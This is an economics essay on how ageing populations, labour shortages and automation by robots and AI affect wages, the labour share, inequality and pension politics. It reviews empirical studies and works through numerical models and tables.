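The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that the country estimate shrinks as the study adds controls, from 23 log points to 4 with all of them included. The range of uncertainty around that last figure includes a sizeable loss. Countries differ in many ways that nobody has measured well, so if the measured differences explain most of the result, unmeasured ones could explain the rest. Smith points out that the study leaves out the quality of political and economic institutions, which Acemoglu has long argued is the main cause of prosperity.

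This objection seems right for the comparison of countries. It weakens the finding on American wages less, because about half of the effect remains after all the controls and the range excludes zero.

Smith has a different concern there. Cities such as Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and fast wage growth later, but they also attracted talented people and knowledge industries from the rest of the country. Adjusting wages for education does not fully solve this, because two people with the same degree can differ greatly in ability. Smith's account also fits the study's finding that the effect falls from 15 log points to 5 when small and large commuting zones count equally. The effect falls because birth rates matter more in large places, which is also where talent gathered. A shortage of workers could have contributed to the growth of these cities, but it is unlikely to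 explain most of Silicon Valley's growth.

Smith also warns against reading too much into the result for total GDP. The best estimate is almost exactly zero, but the 95% range runs from about 25 log points lower to 26 higher. The study therefore did not detect an effect, but it does not rule one out. GDP per working-age adult can also rise because more adults take jobs, as happened in Japan, without anyone producing more per hour.

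A smaller population also means fewer customers, which gives firms less reason to invest. Smith cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who found that drug companies developed more medicines for age groups that were growing. This is consistent with Acemoglu's condition, because medicines do not replace workers. A shrinking population could therefore speed up automation while slowing other kinds of innovation.

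Other researchers have found that ageing slows growth. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell studied American states over three ten-year periods. They estimated that a 10% increase in the share of people aged 60 and over reduced growth in GDP per head by about 5.5% over the decade. Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result but found that it almost vanished without controls for each state's industries. It also became statistically insignificant when they left out Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC.

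Neither the result of Maestas and her co-authors nor the cross-country result of Acemoglu and his co-authors is robust, because the first depends on including certain controls and the second on leaving some out. The commuting-zone result is more robust. When Acemoglu and his co-authors add the industry controls to it, the wage effect over 30 years falls from 11 log points to 7 but remains clearly different from zero.

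Fumio Hayashi compared 52 countries where people already lived long and had few children by 1990. In Acemoglu and colleagues' replication, a 10% higher ratio of older to younger adults goes with growth about 0.35 percentage points lower each year until 2020. They reply that growth should be compared with the change in this ratio rather than its level, and the negative effect then disappears. Hayashi used the level because he thinks young workers do much of the research that advances technology, so a country with few of them would keep growing more slowly even after it stopped ageing. The choice between level and change therefore depends on whether young people mainly invent machines or mainly do work that machines can take over, which is what the two sides disagree about.

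Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, whom Smith quotes, doubts that any of these estimates apply to today's lowest birth rates. At 1.56 children per woman, a population eventually shrinks by about 0.9% a year and still has 40% of its people after a century. At 0.75, it shrinks by 3.35% a year and has 3.5% left. Countries in 1950 and 1975 provide almost no evidence about fertility that low. Fernández-Villaverde told the podcast Works in Progress that low fertility is harmful mainly when it is as low as in South Korea or China. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge that future declines will be faster than any in their data.

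### Military deaths and labour-saving technology

Acemoglu and colleagues compared 31 countries, using deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of a smaller population from those of an older one. Losing 1% of the pre-war population through military deaths was associated with GDP per head 9.1 log points higher in 1985. The same loss through civilian deaths was associated with GDP per head 3.6 log points lower, though that estimate is not statistically significant.

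This is weak evidence that a lack of young workers raises output. In the 18 countries with good data on age, the effect of military deaths is half as large and no longer statistically significant. In the full sample, the effect becomes significant only from 1985, when a soldier born in 1920 would have been 65. By then the soldiers who died would no longer have been young workers, although the children they never had would have been. Germany lost millions of soldiers and grew quickly afterwards, but it was also rebuilding its cities and industry.

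Comparing regions of one country avoids some of these problems, because the regions share laws and a currency. According to Acemoglu and his co-authors, Antonin Bergeaud, Julien Chaniot and Clément Malgouyres found that French regions that had lost more soldiers in the First World War later produced more patents for labour-saving technology. This supports the first step of the argument, that scarce workers lead to new machines, more directly than comparing countries does. It does not show what happened to the wages of the men who came home.

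### Farms that lost their workers

Until the end of 1964, American farms could hire Mexican seasonal workers, called *braceros*, under an agreement between the two governments. The United States then ended the programme, partly to raise the wages of American farm workers. This excluded almost half a million Mexican workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) compared states that had depended on *braceros* to different degrees. They could not detect any effect on the wages or employment of American farm workers, but they could rule out the wage increase that standard theory predicts when technology stays the same.

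Clemens and colleagues attribute this to farmers adopting methods that needed less labour, including mechanical harvesters, and switching to crops that were easier to mechanise. The loss of customers is a less likely explanation, because seasonal workers buy only a tiny part of the crops they pick. This is the clearest case of automation removing the gain that scarcity would otherwise have brought to workers. But automation was relatively easy here, because farmers could change their methods and crops within a few seasons, and nursing homes cannot adapt that quickly.

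In 1927 the Mississippi flooded large parts of the American South, where white landowners relied on poorly paid Black labour. Many Black families left the flooded counties, and the Black population there did not recover. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) found in *When the Levee Breaks* that landowners in these counties later modernised their farms and used more capital than landowners in similar nearby counties that had not flooded. Flood damage may also have contributed, because owners replacing ruined equipment could choose newer machines.

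The landowners profited from farming that used a lot of cheap labour, so they tried to stop Black workers from leaving. Like the lords of Estonia, they preferred keeping workers to replacing them, and mechanised after that failed. Automation and coercion can therefore be alternative responses to the same shortage. Workers who left could look for better pay elsewhere, so they may have gained even if machines held down wages in the counties they came from.

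Ethan Lewis, who co-wrote the *bracero* study, also found that metalworking plants automated more in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s. Hongbin Li and Junsen Zhang studied China's one-child policy, which applied only to the Han majority, and found that provinces with more Han people had faster economic growth between 1978 and 1998. But they compared only 28 provinces and did not test whether automation was the reason.

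### Who receives the extra output

Studies of average output cannot show whether automation makes incomes more or less equal. Consider a firm with ten young workers, one engineer and an owner. Two of the young workers leave, and new machines keep output at 500,000. The table shows two ways the firm could divide that output.

| | Before | Gain goes mostly to owner | Gain goes to young workers |
|---|---|---|---|
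| Young workers | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Pay of each young worker | 30,000 | 33,000 | 37,500 |
| Pay of engineer | 60,000 | 70,000 | 60,000 |
| Income of owner | 140,000 | 166,000 | 140,000 |
| Output per employee | 45,500 | 55,600 | 55,600 |
| Labour share | 72% | 67% | 72% |

Output per employee rises by 22% in both cases. In one, the young workers get a raise of only 10%, and the gap between their income and the owner's widens. In the other, they get a raise of 25%, and inequality within the firm falls. The estimates of GDP per working-age adult would be the same in both cases.

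The higher wages in American commuting zones suggest that workers there received at least part of the gain, if Acemoglu and colleagues are right about the cause. But these are average wages for workers of all ages, so they don't show whether the extra pay went to managers or to packers. The fall in the labour share that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in ageing countries fits better with owners gaining most. But that finding covers only 24 countries over twelve years, and if workers' pension funds own much of the machinery, workers receive some of the owners' gain in retirement.

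## What AI does to the wages of a shrinking workforce

Industrial robots do a limited range of physical work, mostly in factories, so most workers in short supply can still ask for more pay. AI extends automation to work with words, numbers and software. The effect on scarce workers' pay depends first on whether AI can do their whole job or only some of its tasks.

### The cost of a machine as a limit on pay

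Suppose software can do a year of an insurance claims handler's work for 30,000 dollars. Employers then have no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, however few claims handlers remain, because they can buy more software when handlers retire.

The table assumes that insurers spend 4 billion dollars a year on handling claims, whatever each claim costs to handle.

| Claims handlers | Yearly pay without software | With software at 45,000 | With software at 30,000 |
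|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 80,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| 50,000 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 |

Software that costs 45,000 has no effect at first, but it later prevents most of the pay rise the handlers would have got from becoming scarce. If it costs 30,000, it cuts their pay by a quarter before anyone has retired.

The cost of software limits pay in the jobs it can do, but workers may earn more in other jobs. If claims handlers can earn 38,000 elsewhere, they will leave rather than accept 30,000, and software will do all the work. The cost of the software includes checking its output and paying for its mistakes. Pay can stay above that cost if customers will pay extra to deal with a person, or if the law requires one.

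Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a general version of this limit. He considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power. Once computing power is plentiful enough, the wage for work that AI also does is

wage = computing power needed to do the worker's job × value of a unit of computing power.

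If a job would take AI 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit could produce $30 of output elsewhere, the wage for that job is $30,000. The number of workers does not enter this calculation. The wage stays above zero because a worker who does the job frees computing power for other uses.

Like robots developed abroad, AI can reduce pay in a country that was never short of workers. Its developers sell worldwide, so its price can fall below the local wage in such a country, or in one where workers are still scarce.

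### When AI does only part of a job

Suppose 1,000 nurses spend half their time on records and half with patients, and each sees 10 patients a day. AI takes over the records, so each nurse can see 20. If there are still 10,000 patients a day, hospitals need only 500 nurses. But if ageing raises the number of patients to 14,000 while retirements reduce the number of nurses to 700, every nurse still has a full day's work.

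Automation affects the demand for labour in two ways. Machines take over some of the tasks that workers do, which reduces demand for those workers. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, and the resulting increase in output requires more of the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. In the example, ageing makes the productivity effect larger because many more patients need a nurse. Whether nurses' wages go up still depends on whether governments and insurers pay for the extra care.

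Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, puts both effects into one equation. The model economy uses labour, ordinary capital such as buildings, and AI capital such as software and the computers that run it. If AI capital grows by 1% and nothing else changes, the wage changes by

(1 − a) × s − ρ × s percent.

Here a is ordinary capital's share of output, s is AI's share of the combined contribution of labour and AI, and ρ is the ease with which AI replaces labour, which equals 1 − 1/(elasticity of substitution). The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

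Yango sets a at 0.33, s at 0.206 and the elasticity at 2, so ρ is 0.5. With these values, 10% more AI capital raises output per worker by about 1.4%. Displacement offsets about 1.0 percentage point of that, so the wage rises by about 0.35%. AI raises the wage if the elasticity is below about 3 and reduces the labour share if it is above 1, so between those values workers earn more but receive a smaller share of output.

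Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible, because most estimates for capital in general lie between 0.4 and 1.3. But most of that capital consists of buildings and machines that need operators, whereas software that can do all of a claims handler's work is close to a perfect substitute for the handler. Yango's model also keeps the elasticity constant, though it should rise as AI learns to do more kinds of work. The estimates therefore support the prediction that wages will rise where AI assists workers, but provide little evidence about wages where AI replaces them.

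### Who supplies the capital

Longer lives and better AI both raise wages in Yango's main simulation. Longer lives also lower the return on capital, as in other models of ageing, while better AI raises it by giving firms more reason to invest.

In Yango's simulations, a small increase in life expectancy raises the wage by about 0.14%, while an improvement in AI of the same size raises it by only 0.03%. Both changes fade away in the simulations, but in reality survival rates rise slowly and AI is improving fast, so the results don't mean that ageing will matter more than AI in practice. Anton Korinek and McKelvey, whom Yango cites, estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025.

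The return on capital also affects how much workers gain. In the textbook model of growth, people respond to a higher return by saving more until it falls back to its old level. Owners then gain no lasting increase in their rate of return, and workers eventually receive the benefit of cheaper production. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that saving does not catch up completely, because families sometimes lose their fortunes through bad luck or spendthrift heirs. In their basic model,

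return on wealth − discount rate = p × c × capital's share of income.

The discount rate measures how much people prefer to spend now rather than later. In this example, p is the yearly chance that a family loses its fortune, and c measures how reluctant people are to move spending from one year to another. If p is 4% and c is 2, raising capital's share of income from 25% to 40% widens the gap between the return on wealth and the discount rate from 2 to 3.2 percentage points. The return on wealth therefore stays permanently higher. Families that keep their fortunes accumulate wealth faster, so wealth becomes more concentrated, and less of the gain from automation goes to wages.

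Moll and his co-authors used an extended version of the model to simulate the automation of routine American jobs since 1980. In the simulation, real wages fell at the bottom and in the middle, while the highest incomes rose further above the rest. The income needed to enter the top 0.1% went from about 3.5 times the income needed to enter the top 1% to about 4.5 times. This accounts for roughly three-quarters of the actual increase in inequality at the top. However, they chose the amount of automation to match the whole fall in the labour share, so the model exaggerates the effect of automation if other causes contributed to that fall.

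An older population's savings could help workers in this case by paying for more machines and limiting the rise in returns on capital. A country that uses foreign AI may benefit less, because some of the income goes abroad as licence fees. Wossnig (2026) examines this problem in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*.

### Ageing with slow and fast AI

Benzell and colleagues simulate the world economy with both ageing and AI. Each region adopts the newest technology only if this would raise its output. In their slow scenario, automation continues at its recent pace, and the American labour share falls from 66% in 2017 to 63% in 2050. In the fastest scenario, which they call transformative AI, it falls to 40%.

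In these simulations, transformative AI outweighs the effect of ageing on the return on capital. With slow AI, ageing increases saving so much that the worldwide return falls from 5.9% in 2017 to 1.6% in 2100. With transformative AI, the return is 7.4% in 2050 and still about 6% in 2100. Using an earlier population projection with more births raises the 2100 return by only about half a percentage point.

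The table compares the slow scenario with transformative AI. Output is in trillions of 2017 dollars, and total pay is output multiplied by the labour share. The population is the same in both scenarios, so average pay changes by about the same percentage as total pay, unless people choose to work more or less.

| Region and year | Output, slow → fast AI | Labour share, slow → fast AI | Difference in total pay |
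|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2050 | 46.0 → 87.5 | 63% → 40% | +21% |
| United States, 2100 | 110.7 → 238.0 | 63% → 40% | +37% |
| China, 2050 | 61.9 → 51.2 | 59% → 40% | −44% |
| China, 2100 | 114.6 → 159.6 | 59% → 40% | −6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 2050 | 10.0 → 8.0 | 72% → 72% | −20% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 2100 | 29.8 → 23.0 | 72% → 72% | −23% |

American workers gain because their country attracts a huge amount of capital. African workers lose, even though their region never adopts the technology, because investors move capital to countries that do. China also loses capital, and its labour share drops once it adopts the technology in 2042. Chinese workers therefore earn much less in 2050 than they would have with slow AI, even though their number is falling fast. Their total pay is still above its 2017 level.

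The results for China depend on the assumption that labour-saving technology is not profitable there until wages rise much further. That is hard to reconcile with figures from the International Federation of Robotics, which show that 54% of the 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. If Chinese firms adopted AI as early as American ones, investors would have less reason to move capital to the United States, and the differences between the two countries would be smaller.

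Ageing does not make wages more equal in the slow scenario either. Between 2017 and 2050, pay rises by 19% for low-skilled Americans, who make up about three-quarters of workers, and by 93% for the most skilled 4%. Benzell and his co-authors assume that technology will keep favouring skilled workers as it did between 1980 and 2017, and that faster AI reduces the shares of all three skill groups in the same proportion. AI that mainly replaced well-paid professionals would have a different effect, but their model cannot capture it.

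### Higher pay from a smaller share

The American simulation combines a much lower labour share with higher pay. This is possible because

hourly wage = labour share × output per hour.

If output is 100 dollars an hour and the labour share is 60%, the hourly wage is 60 dollars. If the share then falls to 55%, output has to grow by about 9% to keep the wage at 60 dollars. With output at 115 dollars the wage rises to about 63 dollars, but with output at only 105 dollars it falls to about 58 dollars.

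Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that automation usually raises output by more than enough to offset the fall in labour's share of it. They calculate that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other eleven countries, the average labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they think slowed wage growth.

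The principle is sound, but these estimates depend on the unit in which one measures capital. In the simplest version of Autor and Kausik's formula, where the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, a 1% increase in the labour share changes the wage by

1 − labour share × ln(capital per hour of work) percent.

With 200 dollars of capital per hour of work and a labour share of 60%, the result is −2.2, so a falling labour share raises wages. If the same capital is recorded as 0.2 thousand dollars, the result is +2.0, so a falling share reduces wages. But the unit used to measure capital cannot affect a country's wages.

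Benzell and his co-authors point out this difficulty and resolve it with evidence from French factories. There, a one-percentage-point increase in capital's share raised output by 0.3% when capital and labour were held constant. If the labour share falls from 60% to 59% and output rises by only 0.3%, the wage falls by about 1.4%. It recovers only if firms then invest enough to raise output further. Pay can therefore rise while the labour share falls, but this depends heavily on new investment.

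Autor and Kausik also limit their claim to competitive markets. If labour's share of income falls because dominant companies charge more or underpay their staff, wages fall without a compensating gain in output. Even when the average wage rises, workers in the automated occupations may earn less, and owners of capital gain most.

### When AI can do almost everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do more of them. The economy needs every task and cannot easily replace one with another, so the tasks that still require people limit how much the economy can produce, which at first makes workers more valuable.

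Pay falls once firms have automated so many tasks that there are not enough machines to do them all. Some people then do the same tasks as machines and earn the same as a machine would. If one worker and one unit of capital can do the same amount of any automated task, this happens when the share of automated tasks reaches

capital ÷ (capital + workers).

With 400 units of capital and 100 workers, the threshold is 80%. If the workforce shrinks to 80 workers, the threshold rises to 83%. The table shows wages in this example when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The wage with 100 workers and half of all tasks automated is set at 100.

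| Tasks automated | Wage with 100 workers | Wage with 80 workers | Gain from scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 109 | 9% |
| 60% | 100 | 116 | 16% |
| 70% | 78 | 99 | 28% |
| 80% | 39 | 55 | 42% |
| 90% | 39 | 39 | 0% |

Labour scarcity supports wages more as automation advances, because fewer people are left to do the tasks that machines cannot. Eventually, though, it stops affecting wages. Its support is greatest when wages have already fallen a long way, so a shrinking workforce reduces the fall but does not prevent it.

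More capital also raises the threshold. If firms increase their capital from 400 to 900 units, 100 workers remain scarce until 90% of tasks are automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as depending on a race between automation and investment. In one of their scenarios, AI quickly automates office work but leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse, then recover and grow again once investment catches up. In two others, machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years. Output grows about ten times as fast as it would if automation continued at its historical pace, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.

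Restrepo seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He shows that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy would have to pay them at least that much.

The two results are compatible because Restrepo starts from an economy in which people work without computers or other capital. In the table, workers earn 39 both under full automation and when machines can do nothing, so full automation makes them no worse off than having no machines. But today's workers earn far more than that because they have equipment, buildings and land to work with. A group that withdrew into a zone without AI would have to compete with AI companies to rent these things. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee does not hold if other inputs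 are scarce, so wages could still fall below today's level.

How suddenly pay falls depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate each occupation gradually, so workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is a missing technique, pay can drop at once when someone finds it. Until then, people whose work AI cannot yet do may earn unusually high wages. In both cases labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. The economy could keep growing even as the population shrinks, since AI would also do the research that now depends on human scientists.

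### Jobs and pay so far

If AI is already replacing workers faster than ageing removes them, the first signs should appear among beginners in office jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for them in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than paid them less.

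Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies cannot easily explain the result. But the result could still reflect events that affected particular occupations. For example, many firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

Other researchers found little effect in the same period. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025), from the Yale Budget Lab, concluded that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it did during the spread of computers and the internet. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 2%, even in occupations highly exposed to AI.

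These findings do not necessarily conflict. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a large change for them may barely affect national averages. The Danish study covers people who mostly used chatbots as assistants, so it provides little evidence about later AI systems that complete long tasks on their own.

More recent evidence comes from call centres. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, reports that worldwide employment in them is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the call-centre workers who move to another job stay in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association reports that its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so part of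 the decline in rich countries could come from firms moving work abroad. Better websites and apps also reduce calls.

AI can make the least experienced workers more productive while employers hire fewer of them. Yango cites studies showing large productivity gains from AI, especially for beginners. If a call centre can handle all its calls with fewer people and has no additional customers to serve, the displacement effect outweighs any increase in demand for workers.

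In the third quarter of 2026, American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in pay and benefits, according to the International Business Times. Their share for the full year is on course to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929. The 49.6% figure is not directly comparable with the labour share of 53.8% a year earlier, because the two series cover different parts of the economy and treat self-employed people differently.

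AI could reduce the employee share of gross domestic income without replacing any workers. Building data centres has brought large profits to companies that supply chips and computing power. Gross domestic income also includes the money that firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and this amount could grow because AI chips become obsolete quickly. Most importantly, the decline began long before the current AI boom. Autor and Kausik cite a fall in the American labour share from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They list foreign competition, weaker unions, demographic change and the growth of dominant companies among the possible causes. The ageing of firms is another.

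Productivity figures also suggest that AI has not yet replaced workers on a large scale. If firms were producing the same output with far fewer people, output per hour would be growing unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the evidence for productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Some of the productivity growth could also come from other investment or from workers moving to more productive firms.

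### Shortages where AI arrives last

Ageing creates the greatest labour shortages in work that AI has affected least, such as washing, lifting and feeding old people, or building and wiring houses. Many builders and electricians are themselves close to retirement. Korinek and Suh explain part of AI's uneven effect across jobs with Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks people find effortless are very hard for machines. A computer can add two numbers in one operation, but it needs enormous computing power to control a robot walking across uneven ground. People find walking easier than arithmetic because evolution prepared them only for walking.

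Most industrial robots work in factories, where managers can arrange the work around them. Care homes are less predictable, and a mistake can injure someone. Robots there mainly help staff lift and monitor residents. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) used differences in subsidies between Japanese regions to estimate how buying robots affects nursing homes. The robots eased the staff shortage without replacing carers. Homes that bought them had less difficulty keeping staff and employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts. However, the monthly pay of regular staff fell, possibly because they did fewer of the burdensome tasks that had earned them extra money.

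AI can affect wages in care and construction even before robots can do the work, because displaced office workers may look for jobs there. Suppose 30% of a country's workers have office jobs and 10% work in care and construction. If AI displaces a tenth of the office workers and half of them move into care and construction, the workforce there grows by 15%, which would offset many years of retirements.

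Such moves are difficult. A 24-year-old who cannot find office work might train as an electrician, but a 55-year-old accountant probably will not. Care work is often badly paid, and many people find it exhausting. If few people move, a country could have both unemployed clerks and unfilled jobs in nursing homes. Pay would then fall in offices and rise on building sites, which could make wages more equal if the office workers had earned more. But low-paid clerks would lose too, and carers' pay would rise only if governments and families were willing to spend more.

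Retirement can make displacement less painful. If a tenth of an office's staff retire over five years and AI takes over a tenth of its work, the employer does not have to dismiss anyone. The remaining staff keep their jobs, but their labour does not become scarcer, and the young people who would have replaced the retirees have to look for work elsewhere. The result would look much like the fall in hiring that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found.

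### When ageing and AI cancel out

Yango's production function shows how much AI it takes to offset a loss of workers. The figures in the table hold if AI starts with the same share of output as in Yango's main simulation and ordinary capital does not change.

| Elasticity between labour and AI | 10% fewer workers | Twice as much AI capital | Both | 10% fewer workers and ten times as much AI capital |
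|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.9% | +2.8% | +7.0% | +18% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −2.3% | +0.7% | −9% |
| 10 | +3.0% | −4.1% | −1.5% | −19% |

With an elasticity of 2, ageing and AI reinforce each other, because workers are scarce and each has better tools. This is the most favourable outcome for the remaining workers, but it requires AI to leave them tasks that people want more of, as in the nurses example.

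With an elasticity of 5, the two forces nearly cancel out when AI capital doubles. A country could then lose a tenth of its workers without much change in pay, and economists might wrongly conclude that neither ageing nor AI had any effect. More investment in ordinary capital would leave workers better off, and an ageing population's savings could help pay for it, unless they go mainly into housing.

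Wages fall despite the shortage of workers when AI is a close substitute for them and grows much faster than the workforce shrinks. At an elasticity of substitution of 10, a rise of about 63% in AI capital is enough to cancel the wage gain from losing a tenth of workers. Japan's working-age population took about two decades to shrink by a tenth. Yango cites an estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025.

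## Older voters, taxes and the politics of redistribution

Higher wages do little for workers if taxes take the increase. In most rich countries, people at work pay for the pensions of people who have retired. If everyone of working age has a job and everyone older draws a pension, the system balances when

contribution rate = pensioners per worker × pension as a share of the wage.

OECD countries now average 33 pensioners per 100 workers. If pensions are worth half the average wage and workers fund them through a tax on wages, the tax rate has to be 16.5%. The number of pensioners per 100 workers is projected to reach 52 by 2050, which would raise the rate to 26%. Wages would then have to rise by 13% to keep take-home pay the same. If the government held the rate at 16.5% instead, pensions would fall to 32% of the average wage. Ageing countries therefore have to choose some mix of higher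 taxes on wages and lower pensions, unless people retire later or the government taxes something other than wages.

### Why a majority might vote for redistribution

The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published the standard voting model of redistribution in 1981. In their model, every household pays the same percentage of its income in tax and the government divides the revenue equally, so households with below-average incomes gain. A few very high incomes usually pull the average above the median, the income of the household in the middle, so a majority can gain.

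The majority does not vote to share everything, because people work less or hide income when taxes are high. Suppose a tax at rate t raises m(t − t²/2) per household, where m is average income and the squared term is the loss. A household with income y then gains

m(t − t²/2) − ty,

which is largest when t = 1 − y/m.

If five households have incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the average is 40 and the median is 30, so the middle household prefers a tax of 25%. It pays 7.5 and gets back 8.75. The two poorer households want a higher rate and the two richer ones want no tax, so no other rate can win a majority against 25%.

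If a labour shortage raised the middle household's income to 36 while the average stayed at 40, its preferred tax would fall to 10%. More equal wages can therefore weaken support for redistribution. If AI instead raised the highest income from 100 to 150 and changed nothing else, the preferred tax would rise to 40%.

In practice, unequal societies often redistribute less than equal ones, a tendency the economic historian Peter Lindert called the "Robin Hood paradox". Rich people vote more often and pay for campaigns, and poorer voters may care more about issues other than redistribution.

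### What more pensioners do to the vote

*The Aging Population and the Size of the Welfare State* (Razin, Sadka and Swagel, 2001) adds pensioners to this kind of model. Pensioners have no wages to tax, so they vote for high taxes and transfers. But each extra pensioner takes a share of the revenue, so workers get back less of what they pay, an effect economists call fiscal leakage.

To see both effects, suppose the voters are 100 workers, 20 at each of the five incomes above, and a growing number of pensioners. The tax falls only on wages, and everyone receives the same transfer.

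| Pensioners | Average wage income per voter | Wage of the middle voter | Tax rate chosen | Transfer per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 30 | 25% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 36.4 | 30 | 17.5% | 5.8 |
| 30 | 30.8 | 20 | 35% | 8.9 |
| 50 | 26.7 | 20 | 25% | 5.8 |
| 70 | 23.5 | 10 | 57.5% | 9.6 |

The tax falls as long as the middle voter is still a worker on the same wage, because leakage makes redistribution less worthwhile for that worker. It rises when pensioners' votes make a lower-paid worker the middle voter. In a real country, where wages vary smoothly, both effects occur at once, and theory alone does not determine which is stronger.

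The example also leaves out that workers expect to become pensioners. Suppose every worker pays an extra 1,000 a year. With two workers for each pensioner, pensions can rise by 2,000 a year. Someone with 40 years of work and 20 of retirement ahead pays 40,000 and receives 40,000, while someone 13 years from retirement pays only 13,000 for the same 40,000.

The *Transition Report 2025-26* from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) estimates that the median voter worldwide is almost 44, two years older than the median adult because young people vote less, and projects that this age will rise to 49 by 2050. The EBRD estimates that the median voter in advanced European countries is now 13 years from retirement and could be only 8 years from it by 2050. The typical voter will therefore still be a worker, but will have much to gain from generous pensions.

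That gain depends on younger people continuing to pay. If the number of workers per pensioner falls to 1.5, the extra pension shrinks to 1,500 a year, and someone starting work now loses 10,000 over a lifetime. Hollanders and Koster (2011) point out in *The Graying of the Median Voter* that models that predict ever more generous pensions require one vote to bind all later electorates. Using this type of model, the economist Vincenzo Galasso predicted that Spain's spending on social security would rise from 21.3% of wages to 45.5% by 2050.

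### What ageing countries have spent

Razin and his co-authors found that in the United States and western Europe, a higher dependency ratio was associated with lower taxes on labour and less generous transfers. Shelton (2008), in *The Aging Population and the Size of the Welfare State*, traced this surprising result to their measure of dependency, which counted children as well as retired people. If the number of children per 100 workers falls from 50 to 30 while the number of retired people rises from 20 to 30, total dependency falls from 70 to 60 even though the population has aged. When Shelton separated the two groups, a larger share of retired people was associated with higher labour taxes and transfers, and a larger share of children with lower ones.

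That correction removes the main evidence that leakage is the stronger force, but leakage may still matter. *Aging population*, a later paper that extends Razin and colleagues' model, warns that ordinary regressions give biased estimates because they omit characteristics of the median voter.

Hollanders and Koster separated total spending from the generosity of each pension. If the number of pensioners rises by 50% and total spending by 30%, the average pension has fallen by 13%, even though the larger budget could suggest that older people have gained political power. They used data from 30 OECD countries between 1980 and 2005 and controlled for income, unemployment, unions and the type of government. In their main estimates, a higher median age had no significant effect on pension spending as a share of GDP and was associated with lower benefits per retired person. When they measured ageing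 by the dependency ratio instead, spending rose with ageing, but individual pensions still did not become more generous.

Two explanations fit these results. Politicians may compete for votes from every age group, which gives larger groups more influence but leaves smaller ones with some. Or older voters may hold back because workers would work less if taxes rose too far. In both cases the generations share the cost, through higher contributions and lower pensions. The data end in 2005, before most of today's ageing, and Hollanders and Koster used the median age of the whole population because they had no figures for voters. Still, the evidence gives little support to forecasts that older electorates will vote themselves larger pensions.

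### What older voters want

Young people as well as old support spending on pensions. In surveys from 35 economies in 2016, 71% of people wanted the government to spend more on pensions, while 43% wanted it to spend more on the unemployed, and the EBRD found a similar gap among young respondents. According to the International Monetary Fund, governments never implemented almost half of the measures they had adopted to encourage people to retire later.

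Age makes more difference when people have to choose between spending priorities. The EBRD's 2022–23 survey asked people, mostly in the regions where it operates, to name the top priority for public spending.

| Top priority | Aged 18–35 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 38% | 18% |
| Health | 34% | 42% |
| Pensions | 4% | 25% |

Spending decisions do not always follow these preferences. James Poterba found in 1997 that American states with more old people spent less per schoolchild, especially where the old and the young belonged to different racial groups. But Helen Ladd and Sheila Murray compared counties instead of states and found almost no effect. Old people may be more willing to pay for schools in their own area, where good schools also support the value of their houses.

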